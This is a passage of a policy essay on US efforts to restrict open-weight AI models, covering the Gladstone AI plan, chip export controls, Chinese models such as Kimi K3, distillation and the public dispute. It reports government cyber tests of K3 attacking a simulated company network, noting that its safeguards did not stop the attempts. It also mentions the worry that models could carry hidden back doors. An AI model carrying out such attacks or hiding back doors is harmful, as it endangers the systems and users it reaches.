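While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House intervened in another release without issuing an order. Two of its offices asked OpenAI to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

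OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, though it said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead with its launch. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted", and pointed to the president's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing of new models. By the official's account, the government had no legal power over the launch and had not claimed any.

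OpenAI's agreement to wait 13 days looks more like Gladstone's voluntary fallback than its emergency powers, and it went better than Mowshowitz's scepticism might suggest. But OpenAI expected a public launch throughout, whereas Gladstone wanted an open-ended halt to training larger models. OpenAI had also just seen the government force a competitor's best models offline, so its agreement is weak evidence of what companies would do without that pressure.

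### What an order could do about published weights

The government could halt Fable 5 because the weights were on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published them at launch, Lutnick's letter would have made it close its own service and perhaps delete its own files, but everyone who had downloaded the model would still have it. Even an order with a 90-minute deadline would come too late to stop some downloads. The largest Llama 3.1 model takes 1.8 hours to download at one gigabit a second, so someone who started 20 minutes before such an order arrived would have the whole file before the deadline.

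The dispute also could not have ended as it did if the weights had been published. Anthropic could strengthen the safeguards on its own servers and bring the model back for everybody, but it could not have changed other people's copies.

Export law applies more clearly to weights than to hosted models. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" because they are the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. The Commerce Department would therefore have had a stronger case for stopping Anthropic from sending unpublished weights abroad than for stopping a foreigner from querying a hosted model.

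That advantage probably disappears on publication. The export regulations exempt software that is already in wide circulation. The Harvard essay raises this exemption as a possible defence even for Fable 5, and a model that anyone can download has a much better claim to it. A developer might argue that uploading the weights to a public site immediately takes them outside the rules. The government would answer that the developer needed a licence before the upload, and its case would be much stronger if it had said so beforehand.

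The emergency powers Gladstone proposes would be less effective once a model's weights had been published. Officials could still order American websites to remove the model and cloud companies to stop running it, which might considerably reduce the use of a model that needs a data centre. These orders would not stop people from running the model on suitable hardware of their own.

Orders against hosted models are also less useful if an open model can do the same thing. The four House members asked Lutnick whether other public models, including unrestricted open-weight ones, had the ability that worried him. If they did, attackers could use those models, while people defending their own systems lost a tool they had been using.

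The GPT-5.6 arrangement is the more useful precedent for a developer that intends to publish a model's weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in similar stages, and a government test before the final stage would give officials a chance to stop the upload if they knew it was coming.

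## Models published outside the United States

The government could ask OpenAI to delay a launch because OpenAI is an American company, but it lacks that leverage over a developer in Paris or Beijing. Greg Allen of CSIS raised this problem when TIME asked him about outlawing the publication of weights. He sympathized with the worry that open models make the risks harder for policymakers to manage, but said any ban would have to account for people who are not bound by American law. He suggested that open-source developers might relocate to Europe.

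Some developers might leave the United States to publish their models' weights. A hobbyist wouldn't need to move, since a friend abroad could upload the file, but Meta would find it much harder to leave. Mowshowitz thought that thresholds as low as those in Gladstone's example would drive AI development overseas, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries rather than to China. That would be an easier problem for Gladstone than a move to China, because a friendly government might agree to copy the American rules.

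Developers who already worked abroad were a bigger problem. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, and the French company Mistral published Mistral Large 2 the next day. Mistral's model was roughly comparable, though a little weaker, and its free licence covered only research and other non-commercial use. If an American ban had stopped Meta, people could still have downloaded a model of about GPT-4's standard a day later.

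Thierer (2024) makes a related argument about competition in *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments*, which he sent to NTIA on behalf of the R Street Institute, a think tank, nine days after Gladstone released its plan. The filing concerns open AI in general and does not discuss the plan. Thierer describes "global innovation arbitrage", in which developers and investors move to wherever governments treat them best. He argues that a restriction that binds American developers but not potential adversaries could damage innovation and security, and that the greatest danger would be for the United States to lack powerful AI of its own.

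Thierer's main example is Falcon 180B, which a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi published in September 2023, less than two months after Llama 2. Falcon had 180 billion weights to Llama 2's 70 billion, and Thierer concludes that America's supremacy in open models had lasted less than two months. His conclusion holds only for size, which is a poor measure of ability. The institute also trained Falcon on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, and the US government could have told Amazon not to rent them out. The training took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP by the usual approximation, enough for Tier 3.

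### Chips first, a treaty later

Thierer concedes that the United States has considerable leverage over some countries, but he thinks it could not set AI policy for the whole world without extreme steps such as armed intervention. Harris and colleagues are more hopeful. Their fifth line of effort would extend the American safeguards to other countries, and much of the leverage for doing so would come from chips.

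The executive branch would start with tighter export controls, which it can impose without other countries' agreement. Export licences might then require chips that can report a large training run. Such a run is hard to hide from monitoring built into the chips, because thousands of them have to exchange results continually. Cloud companies would also have to report on their customers, since a developer can rent chips without importing any.

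Next, the United States and its allies would form an AI Supply Chain Control Regime to limit who gets advanced chips and the means of making them. American diplomats would meanwhile try to persuade other governments that the dangers are real. In one step that Mowshowitz mentions, the US ambassador to the United Nations would start the process of creating an intergovernmental commission on frontier AI. Gladstone's goal is a treaty that applies the safeguards everywhere, with an International AI Agency to check that countries comply. Gladstone cites past work against nuclear proliferation as a precedent.

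Gladstone AI concentrates on hardware because it thinks attempts to control open models after release do not work. Millions of people can copy a file at almost no cost. Advanced chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from very few places. Nvidia designs most of them in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Most of the countries that Gladstone lists as important to the supply chain are American allies. A few governments acting together could therefore limit who trains large models, whereas stopping a file from circulating would require nearly every government to cooperate and a great deal of surveillance.

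Hardware controls have their own weaknesses. Gladstone AI points out that a government cannot take back chips it has already let out of the country, so the controls have to come early. TIME reports that Gladstone AI is also concerned that too much regulation could strengthen foreign chip industries and cause the United States to lose its influence over supply. Mowshowitz thinks Gladstone AI was right for this reason not to ask for more intrusive monitoring.

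Chip controls also wouldn't stop a country with enough chips from training a model and publishing it, and people elsewhere would need far fewer chips to run the model than to train it. Only the treaty would address this. Until China signed, the plan would depend on keeping Chinese developers too short of chips to build anything dangerous.

### Why would China agree?

Mowshowitz shares Gladstone AI's goal of a treaty but asks why China would sign. He sums up the supply-chain regime as "AI for me (and my friends) but not for thee", and finds nothing in the plan about what China would want in return or what happens if it refuses.

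The plan's domestic limits strengthen Mowshowitz's objection. If China stayed outside the plan, the United States could normally try to keep so far ahead that Chinese models mattered less. But American companies cannot stay far ahead for long if they may not train models above 10^25 FLOP. Mowshowitz concludes that the strict limits work without China only if the allies can cut off its chip supply and it cannot make decent chips itself, which he doubts.

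Chinese leaders might sign an agreement because they fear losing control of AI themselves, or because an American training limit would spare them an expensive race. They could also come to dislike open publication for their own reasons. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's leading models, according to the newsletter siliconsandstudio. This is some evidence that Beijing's support for open weights could change. But even if China kept its best models at home to protect a commercial lead, it would not have agreed to inspections of its data centres.

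Gladstone AI acknowledges that countries may race to build their own advanced AI and that geopolitics could make coordination harder. According to Mowshowitz's summary, its closing list of open problems includes bad incentives, the lack of a reliable way to verify compliance, and better algorithms that could eventually defeat the plan even if it worked at first. Better algorithms also affect China's decision, since limits on chips are a weaker threat to a country that expects to need fewer of them.

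### How close the Chinese models came

DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had previewed the first such model, o1, only four months earlier, and in DeepSeek's own tests R1 about matched the full version of o1 in mathematics and programming. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as R1. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reports that developers in blind tests preferred K3's code for the visible parts of websites to that of every leading American model, including Fable 5.

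*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that both models performed close to the best of their time on popular benchmarks. The China analyst Ryan Fedasiuk said that the gap with the U.S. had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

Government tests generally show a wider gap. NIST reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones in 2025. CAISI got a similar result that November when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) explains part of the disagreement between estimates. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. But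 on the tests that CAISI had chosen in advance, which included non-public questions, V4 matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, so the eight-month figure is probably more accurate.

K3 was further behind in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In the test on 41 Chrome flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running code of its own choosing on the target. The best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

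Even so, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it a way in, though their simulated network had no defenders. They also tested the American models without the safeguards that members of the public face. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal without special access, the gap between K3 and the American models may therefore be much smaller than the difference in their scores.

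### What they trained on

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. The chips already sold stayed in China, which is consistent with Gladstone's warning about early controls.

Less is known about K3. Moonshot has had access to 20,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, a group that includes the H100, through its backer Alibaba. The Next Web reports that the chips' location is unclear and that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes used restricted chips in foreign data centres and rented out the capacity in China. If all 20,000 were as fast as H100s, they could match GPT-4's training compute in about a month. The same number of H20s, Hopper chips that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, would take nearly seven months.

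White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A person familiar with the company told reporters that it could access them through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it bought or rented them. Buying them would break American rules, while renting them abroad was generally legal. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, the US government says Moonshot both bought and rented the chips.

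The Commerce Department acted against such rentals on 16 November 2026. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Companies also need additional licences to sell chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. The identification rule resembles the reports that Gladstone wanted from cloud companies, but it came four months after K3.

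This history supports the authors' view that chips matter. Chinese laboratories still wanted American chips, and Moonshot was reportedly seeking more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for its next model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese developers talk about their shortage of computing power "all the time".

But Chan also argues, in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that the chip shortage makes publishing weights more attractive. A company without enough chips to serve every user can publish its model, let others host it and still gain influence. Chan does not think this fully explains the Chinese preference for openness. But Gladstone's plan would introduce chip controls years before the treaty, and in the meantime they would give Chinese companies another reason to publish.

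### Distillation

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. American companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and two other Chinese developers of illicitly distilling Claude.

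In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios defended ordinary distillation but called covert, industrial-scale copying unacceptable. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's. His colleague Dean Ball said that distillation could not explain K3's performance. Ball's remark deserves some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and would benefit if people thought K3 was a copy.

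The dates also make it unlikely that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities. Because of the government's 18-day shutdown, Fable had been publicly available for less than four weeks in total when K3 came out. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, and those of older Claude models for longer, but it still had to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

The Decoder suggests that K3's weak results in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. Distillation could plausibly explain the hacking results, since Fable's safeguards blocked some of the questions whose answers a copier would want. But K3 might show the same pattern if the company behind it simply cared more about website code. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation contributed to K3. Chan told PBS that separating distillation from legitimate requests would be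 like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

According to Mowshowitz, Harris and his co-authors warn in section 0.5.1.7 that someone could use a hosted model to train a new one cheaply. A ban on publishing weights would not prevent this. If a Chinese company distils a closed American model and publishes the result, anyone can download a model with some of the American model's abilities, even though the American model's own weights never left its developer's servers.

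### What an American ban could have done alone

NTIA pointed out in July 2024 that the risks of open weights would persist despite American restrictions if other capable countries did not adopt their own. R1 and K3 are examples, since an American law against publication would not have applied to either. By 2026 the most capable open models were Chinese, so the law would have denied researchers and companies the American alternatives while leaving the stronger Chinese models available to attackers.

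A ban might have slowed Chinese developers a little. Mowshowitz wrote in 2024 that China got almost all its AI abilities from the United States, some of them through open weights. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up that Thierer cites as a serious rival, based its model's architecture on Llama's. But Llama 2 was already public when Gladstone finished its plan, and by the end of 2024 DeepSeek was using a substantially different design. A law passed after March 2024 would probably have come too late to deprive Chinese companies of much.

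None of this tests the whole plan, because the United States never tried the international half, which called for a treaty, a verification agency and a chip regime. The Trump administration rescinded a global rule on chip exports in May 2025, a few days before it was due to take effect, the United States Studies Centre notes. The closest equivalent to the proposed allied regime is Pax Silica, a State Department effort to build an American-led supply chain for AI and chips. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) describes its aim as reducing reliance on Chinese technology, which is different from limiting large training runs.

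K3 can be used to argue for or against the plan. Supporters can argue that Moonshot depended on American chips and that strict controls, with no rentals abroad, would have stopped it. Critics can argue that the controls in place leaked badly and that tighter ones would have leaked too. They can add that Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia's best chips to build up its own industry, which would weaken American leverage over time. The evidence does not settle this dispute, but it does show that the domestic ban depended on the international measures, so Congress would have had little security reason to pass the ban without a realistic prospect of those measures.

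### Proposals to keep Chinese weights out

Some American politicians wanted to keep Chinese models out of the country. Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would have banned imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China. Wilful violations would have carried the export-control statute's penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Congress did not pass the bill.

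Gladstone's proposal was aimed at people who publish weights, while Hawley's bill could have made downloading them a crime. Under a broad reading of "import", a student who put R1 on a laptop would have broken the law. The bill would also have banned exports of American AI to China. That ban might have outlawed American open-weight releases as well, because weights posted on a public website are available in China.

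The Trump administration considered narrower measures in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four:

- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist;
- an official warning about the laboratories from security agencies;
- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach;
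- rules based on the department's powers over supply chains.

Officials who feared stifling innovation killed all four. K3 revived the idea in July 2026, and officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that officials were still negotiating in August over access to Chinese models and government purchases of them.

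A complete ban would have been very hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that anyone can download the weights. The Entity List would be poorly suited to a ban, since it mainly restricts what people may supply to a listed company, not what they may copy from it. A rule for cloud companies would have more effect on a model as large as K3, because most users have to rent the hardware to run it. Even at one byte per weight, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which is the memory of 35 H100s.

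Such a rule would stop mostly American businesses. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service and that the coding company Anysphere built a product on a version of Kimi. Focusing on these companies makes sense if officials fear hidden flaws in Chinese models or dependence on Chinese suppliers. But it does little to prevent the attacks that worried Gladstone, because an attacker could run K3 on a foreign cloud and use it against an American hospital.

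Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) recommends holding all models to the same rule, whatever their origin. Models would have to pass tests for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control before entering the American market. This would be fairer to careful Chinese companies than a ban, and it would give a company like Moonshot a commercial reason to add safeguards. But a developer that gives its weights away can do without the American market more easily than one that sells access, and its users could remove the safeguards.

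By November 2026 the administration was considering a much milder measure that would require companies using Chinese models to say so on their websites, in the hope that embarrassment would deter them. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

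## The dispute over "banning open source" and the authors' corrections

The public argument about Gladstone AI's proposal began with an article in TIME and took place mostly in March 2024. Hawley's bill and the later ideas for keeping Chinese models out did not come from the firm.

TIME had obtained the plan early and published its exclusive on 11 March, the day of the release, along with a companion piece on worried employees at AI companies. Anyone could read the 13-page executive summary, but Mowshowitz had to request the full plan, and he described himself as media when he did. The Decoder reported that both documents were available on Gladstone AI's website, presumably because the request form was there. At least one member of an online forum had skimmed the full plan on the first day. But a reader would normally have started with the summary, which contains nothing about outlawing the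 publication of model weights.

The plan's length was another obstacle. Mowshowitz counted 284 pages, or 161 without the appendixes, references and acknowledgements, while TIME counted 247. Most people who heard about the proposal on weights probably learned of it from one sentence in TIME, or from someone who had read it.

### One sentence and its retellings

News coverage dropped the recommendation's qualifications in stages. TIME dropped "consider" when it returned to the subject later in its article. The Decoder based its story largely on TIME's. Its headline, which began "Banning open source AI models", also dropped the limit to powerful models, and the line below it mentioned "jail time if necessary". The Decoder restored the limit in the body of the article, under the subheading "Prison for open-source AI?"

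Omitting the word "consider" made less difference than it might seem, because the plan's licensing and liability rules would restrict publication anyway. The word may have been partly diplomatic, since the people who resisted printing "extinction" might well have objected to a flat demand for a ban. This is a guess, because Edouard Harris did not mention the passage on weights when he recalled their resistance.

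Losing the capability limit was more serious. "Open source AI models" includes thousands of small programs that transcribe speech or sort photographs, which the proposal was not about. The plan even warns about the effect of regulatory burdens on small organisations, in a passage that VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* quotes. Still, developers of leading open models had reason to be alarmed by the headline. Under the thresholds in the plan's example, "powerful" would have included Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and even Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which fits on a phone.

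TIME also explained "weights" as a model's "inner workings". That is a fair simplification for a general magazine, but it could suggest that explaining how a model works would become a crime. The plan has a separate section on limiting the publication of research, so readers could easily have confused the two proposals. The Decoder's headline then replaced "weights" with "open source", and a programmer might reasonably have wondered whether ordinary software was at risk too.

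### How much of the coverage was about weights

TIME's own headline was about an "extinction-level" threat. The recommendation on weights first appears in the article's third or fourth paragraph, listed after a limit on training and a licensing scheme. Both of those measures would have affected the industry at least as much.

Most of the other coverage also focused on catastrophe. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, put weapons of mass destruction in the headline of its story, *Government Commissioned Report* (2024), and named stolen models and loss of control as the plan's two main concerns. CDO Magazine, which is for data executives, listed limits on training compute, chip controls and money for safety research as ways to reduce the risks. None of the six questions that Jeremie Harris answered for GZERO Media was about open models. The forum member who had skimmed the plan liked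 it and summarised it as export controls, a new agency and treaties, without mentioning the proposal on weights.

A second VentureBeat article, on the politics of AI safety, described a debate that "swirled on X". It named three critics, only one of whom had written about open source. Meanwhile, the government was asking the public about open weights through NTIA's consultation, which gave people with a stake in the question a better place to argue. Stability AI described Gladstone's scheme in its filing, but Thierer's long submission for the R Street Institute did not mention it.

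The controversy over weights was fairly small, although the press rarely covers posts on X, and the argument there may have been louder than these articles suggest. Developers and investors fought a far bigger public campaign later that year against SB 1047, the Californian safety bill, probably because a governor might sign it, while Gladstone's plan was only advice that the State Department had paid for and not endorsed.

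### Objections to the policy

Ben Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which published model weights and stood to lose from the proposal. Mowshowitz praised him for reading the plan before criticising it. Judging by the replies from Mowshowitz and Edouard Harris, Brooks was mostly concerned with the tiers and their compute thresholds. He was also the contact for Stability AI's filing, which drew the government's attention to the criminal penalties. He continued the argument in his 2025 essay on precaution, when the plan was no longer in the news.

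Mowshowitz agreed with Brooks that the thresholds were too low but defended the tiers, which he thought were the only sane way to build such a system. Their disagreement was narrower than the word "ban" suggests. If the threshold for keeping weights private had been a hundred times higher, Stability AI could have kept publishing for some time, though it would still have had reason to worry that someone might lower the threshold later.

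Greg Allen of CSIS objected that an American law would not bind foreign developers and that the government was unlikely to outlaw large training runs. The Decoder noted that Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, saw open source as a building block of safer AI. This was his general position, not a reply to Gladstone, but it was the opposite of Gladstone's view, and Meta was the company most affected by the proposal.

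The authors expected the complaint that regulation would hurt American companies. By Mowshowitz's account, they reply in section 0.4.2 of the plan that their measures would leave most AI work alone. They concede that a company that has been ignoring the danger to others will lose something when it has to stop. They also argue that better security would help American developers on balance, because foreign rivals could no longer steal their work.

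The security argument is good for a company that sells access to its models, but it offers little to Stability AI, which gained customers and outside improvements by giving its weights away. Mowshowitz thought the rules as written would gravely harm American competitiveness, but that his higher thresholds would make the effect minimal except on future models that might be dangerous.

Mowshowitz also complained that the authors had left out what he considered the best argument against them, that governments are bad at regulating. Interested parties rewrite a rule before it passes, officials apply it in ways nobody intended, and later governments extend it. A law restricting the weights of models that could help make a pathogen might, after a few years of lobbying, protect established companies from free competitors. He still preferred the risk of bad rules to having no rules, which he thought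 was unacceptable. Someone less worried about AI could accept his description of government and reach the opposite conclusion.

Supporters tended to back the plan as a whole without defending its proposal to outlaw publishing the weights of highly capable models. Mowshowitz, the most thorough of them, called the interventions "directionally wise, but extreme in their prices". He preferred the whole package to doing nothing if other countries joined in, but he considered that impractical any time soon. TIME cited polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 77% of voters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. That result shows support for regulation in general, and many of the same voters might have opposed prison for publishing a model.

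### The interviews

Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, declined to comment on the plan to VentureBeat but pointed to a post on X that he said summed up his view. VentureBeat took the post to be about how unscientific the authors' survey was. One commenter joked that a Twitter poll would have produced more representative data.

The authors had asked people about the chance that AI would cause "global and irreversible" effects during 2024, and publicised answers ranging from 4% to 20%. Mowshowitz put his own estimate near the bottom of that range, if the question meant a catastrophe with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. But he found the wording strange, since an election result might also count as global and irreversible. People who gave different answers may have had different events in mind.

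Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the authors already knew who the field's main contributors were, many of them personally, and tried to reach every important group with an informed opinion, including people sceptical of the risks. They also held workshops where government specialists in weapons of mass destruction looked for faults in the analysis and recommendations. This was a sensible way to collect arguments and find mistakes, but it was not a survey, so Gomez's complaint was fair if VentureBeat read it correctly.

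It does little to weaken the case against publishing weights. That case depends on how easily people can remove a model's safeguards, which researchers have measured by removing them. The interviews matter more for the plan's claims about what goes on inside AI companies.

### Motives and the super PAC

VentureBeat's reporter had been covering effective altruism's influence in Washington. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI catastrophes. Some critics suspected that Gladstone AI shared its outlook. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, pointed out that Edouard Harris had once written about the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that destroys everything else in order to make paperclips. Harris had called it "a very deep and interesting question".

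Harris wrote this in reply to a reader's question about his research, which used simulations to study how agents gain and lose the ability to reach different goals. He suggested that a paperclip maximizer would first build up that ability and then use it up, and proposed a small experiment to check. The remark shows that he took ideas from the AI safety community seriously, but the brothers were open about that. They told VentureBeat that they had left their previous company because GPT-3 alarmed them. Mowshowitz wrote that Gladstone AI had no funding from effective altruism and no links to it. Harris's interest in a thought experiment is also not evidence about what criminals could do with a downloaded model.

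Mark Beall's new job was a better reason for suspicion. His group, Americans for AI Safety, was a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on campaigning if it does not coordinate with candidates. Beall said it was, as far as he knew, the first devoted to AI safety. He founded it with Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement, and planned a national campaign to educate voters. He told VentureBeat that he had secured initial investments and would raise millions of dollars, but the group did not disclose to TIME how much its donors had committed.

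Jeremie Harris said that Beall ran the group entirely independently and that Gladstone AI had no part in the decision to launch it on the day the plan came out. Beall drew a closer connection, praising the plan as an "academic paper", adding that "now, the real work begins", and calling on Congress to pass a first law.

Beall had been chief executive when the firm briefed the State Department before the contract, and he helped write what Jeremie Harris called "neutral" analysis. Readers therefore had good reason to want to know that he was now raising money to get AI safety laws passed. He could have chosen the date without help from his old colleagues, since a launch that day was bound to get more attention, and it is not odd for someone who expects a catastrophe to go into politics to prevent it. His statements to TIME and VentureBeat did not mention open weights, so the episode bears more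 on the plan's neutrality in general than on this proposal.

### Falcon's summary

William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, which makes an open-source platform for developing AI, complained on X that TIME was predicting an "extinction level event" and blaming it on open models. He called the claim very silly and said closed AI was more likely to cause such an event.

TIME had reported that AI in general could, in the worst case, pose an extinction-level threat. Falcon changed "could" to "will" and blamed the whole danger on open models. TIME's article put the extinction warning and the recommendation on weights within a few paragraphs of each other, which may explain why he combined them.

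Falcon's own opinion was closer to the plan than he seems to have realised. He was defending open models, but Harris and his co-authors had mainly accused closed developers. They were very worried about these companies, which in their view were racing to build systems they might lose control of. Mowshowitz, who supported the plan, also said that most of his worry was about what would come out of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

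### "Solely examples"

Mowshowitz published *On the Gladstone Report* on 21 March 2024, and Edouard Harris replied in a comment. He made one correction, which he said also applied to most of what Brooks had written. All the numerical thresholds in the plan, he wrote, were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". They were meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds from the plan's principles. The authors expected officials to spend several months digesting the plan, and the field moved so fast that any firm number could be out of date by then.

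Harris was right about the text, since the executive summary describes the scheme as an "example regulatory regime". He posted screenshots of similar disclaimers from the full plan and said there were several more. Jeremie Harris had already given VentureBeat much the same account, of fixed frameworks with some details left open until implementation, so the correction was not a retreat under pressure.

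Mowshowitz accepted the correction and was sorry to have missed the point. But he told Harris that the warning needed to appear everywhere a reader might see the numbers in isolation. Even then, he expected people to say that the figures were technically not a proposal "but of course it will be treated like one", and he thought there was some truth in that. He advised using example numbers that the authors would choose if they had to choose that day.

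Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. A proposal to restrict "powerful" models means almost nothing until someone specifies which models are powerful, and only the example in the plan did that. The authors derived its numbers from their target of 18 months' warning, so a regulator with the same method and target would get similar ones. Harris could therefore disown the numbers only by conceding that 18 months might be more warning than the country needed.

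The example also made it harder for the authors to present themselves as moderates. Jeremie Harris complained to VentureBeat that the debate had become polarised between technology companies lobbying for light regulation and people demanding "an unrealistic full stop on AI progress". By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, the example would have outlawed the training of models already on sale. Someone who saw only that chart would probably have counted Gladstone AI among those demanding a full stop.

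### What Harris did not correct

If the numbers were only examples, nobody can say that Gladstone AI wanted to outlaw publishing a model as weak as GPT-3.5. A regulator could follow the plan and still set the publication threshold above every open model of the time. This answers a large part of Brooks's criticism as Harris described it.

Harris did not dispute the recommendation to consider a ban, the tier in which developers would have to keep weights private, the duty to safeguard them, or the criminal penalties. Apart from the thresholds, he wrote, Mowshowitz had done "a good and accurate job of summarizing the document". Mowshowitz's summary describes the liability section as partly a ban on open weights, and presumes that developers could not publish Tier 3 models. Harris's comment was an obvious place to object if he considered this a serious misreading. His silence does not prove that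 he agreed with every line, though, because he was replying to a very long post and especially wanted to fix one thing.

He praised open source to TIME and told VentureBeat that he hoped for more open releases. These statements correct the idea that he was hostile to open-source software or wanted to stop all publication for good, but they do not withdraw the recommendation either. He told TIME that the authors had looked for ways around such a measure, which implies that they had not found any. A developer with a powerful model would apparently have had to wait until somebody could measure the danger.

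### From publication to theft

The brothers told VentureBeat in 2024 that they might update their recommendations as needed. Their next major work, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), examines how the US government could build an AI far more capable than people at everything, and how it could stop China from stealing or sabotaging it. They spent a year on the investigation and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators. The chapters cover data centres, chips, staff, cybersecurity and the chain of command, but none is devoted to open release.

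The introduction describes the 2024 work as an investigation into poor security at AI companies and does not mention the proposal to restrict publication. Insiders told the brothers that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. The brothers cite public cases of espionage in support, such as phishing attacks on OpenAI employees and a former Google engineer who took trade secrets. None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, so the claim about stolen weights rests on anonymous testimony.

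Harris and Harris had probably not come to favor publication, since they describe leading models' weights as "increasingly key U.S. national security assets". They do want ordinary Americans to benefit eventually, through an economic "offramp" that would not compromise national security. That sounds more like supervised access than free downloads, though the phrase is vague enough to allow some of both.

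Open models did come up in *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in which the brothers discussed the new report. The host, Nathan Labenz, suggested that China did not seem to be racing the United States, because its companies were giving away their best models. Jeremie Harris replied that outsiders could not know whether these were the best, because they could not see what the companies kept on their own servers. He believed that the Communist Party now approved the general strategy behind such releases. He said the party might want to flood the West with models that avoid certain political subjects, or to win the public's trust in AI agents that contain hidden back doors. He also mentioned a commercial motive, as cheap Chinese models were already hurting Meta.

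He gave no example of a back door, and the claim about party approval was his inference. Edouard Harris suspected that DeepSeek had not been closely tied to the party before the end of 2024, because its founder had publicly complained that American export controls were working, which contradicted the official line.

In that exchange neither brother repeated or withdrew the 2024 recommendation, but the danger they described had changed. In 2024 Edouard Harris worried that a stranger would turn a published model into a weapon, whereas the concern in 2025 was that a Chinese company might publish a model with hidden faults. An American law against publishing weights would not stop a Chinese company from doing so.

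The brothers had also become more pessimistic about the diplomacy that a domestic ban depended on. Their 2024 plan was supposed to end in a treaty with inspections. On the podcast, Jeremie Harris said that officials who had negotiated with China were clear that "there is no deal to be done with China under current circumstances". A deal would need technical means of checking compliance, which did not exist. Edouard Harris thought the chance of developing them was remote, but that it was still worth spending a few billion dollars to try. If the brothers were right, a ban on publishing American weights would have had to work for years without the treaty meant to bind other countries to the same rule.

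## What the US government did about open weights, 2024 to 2026

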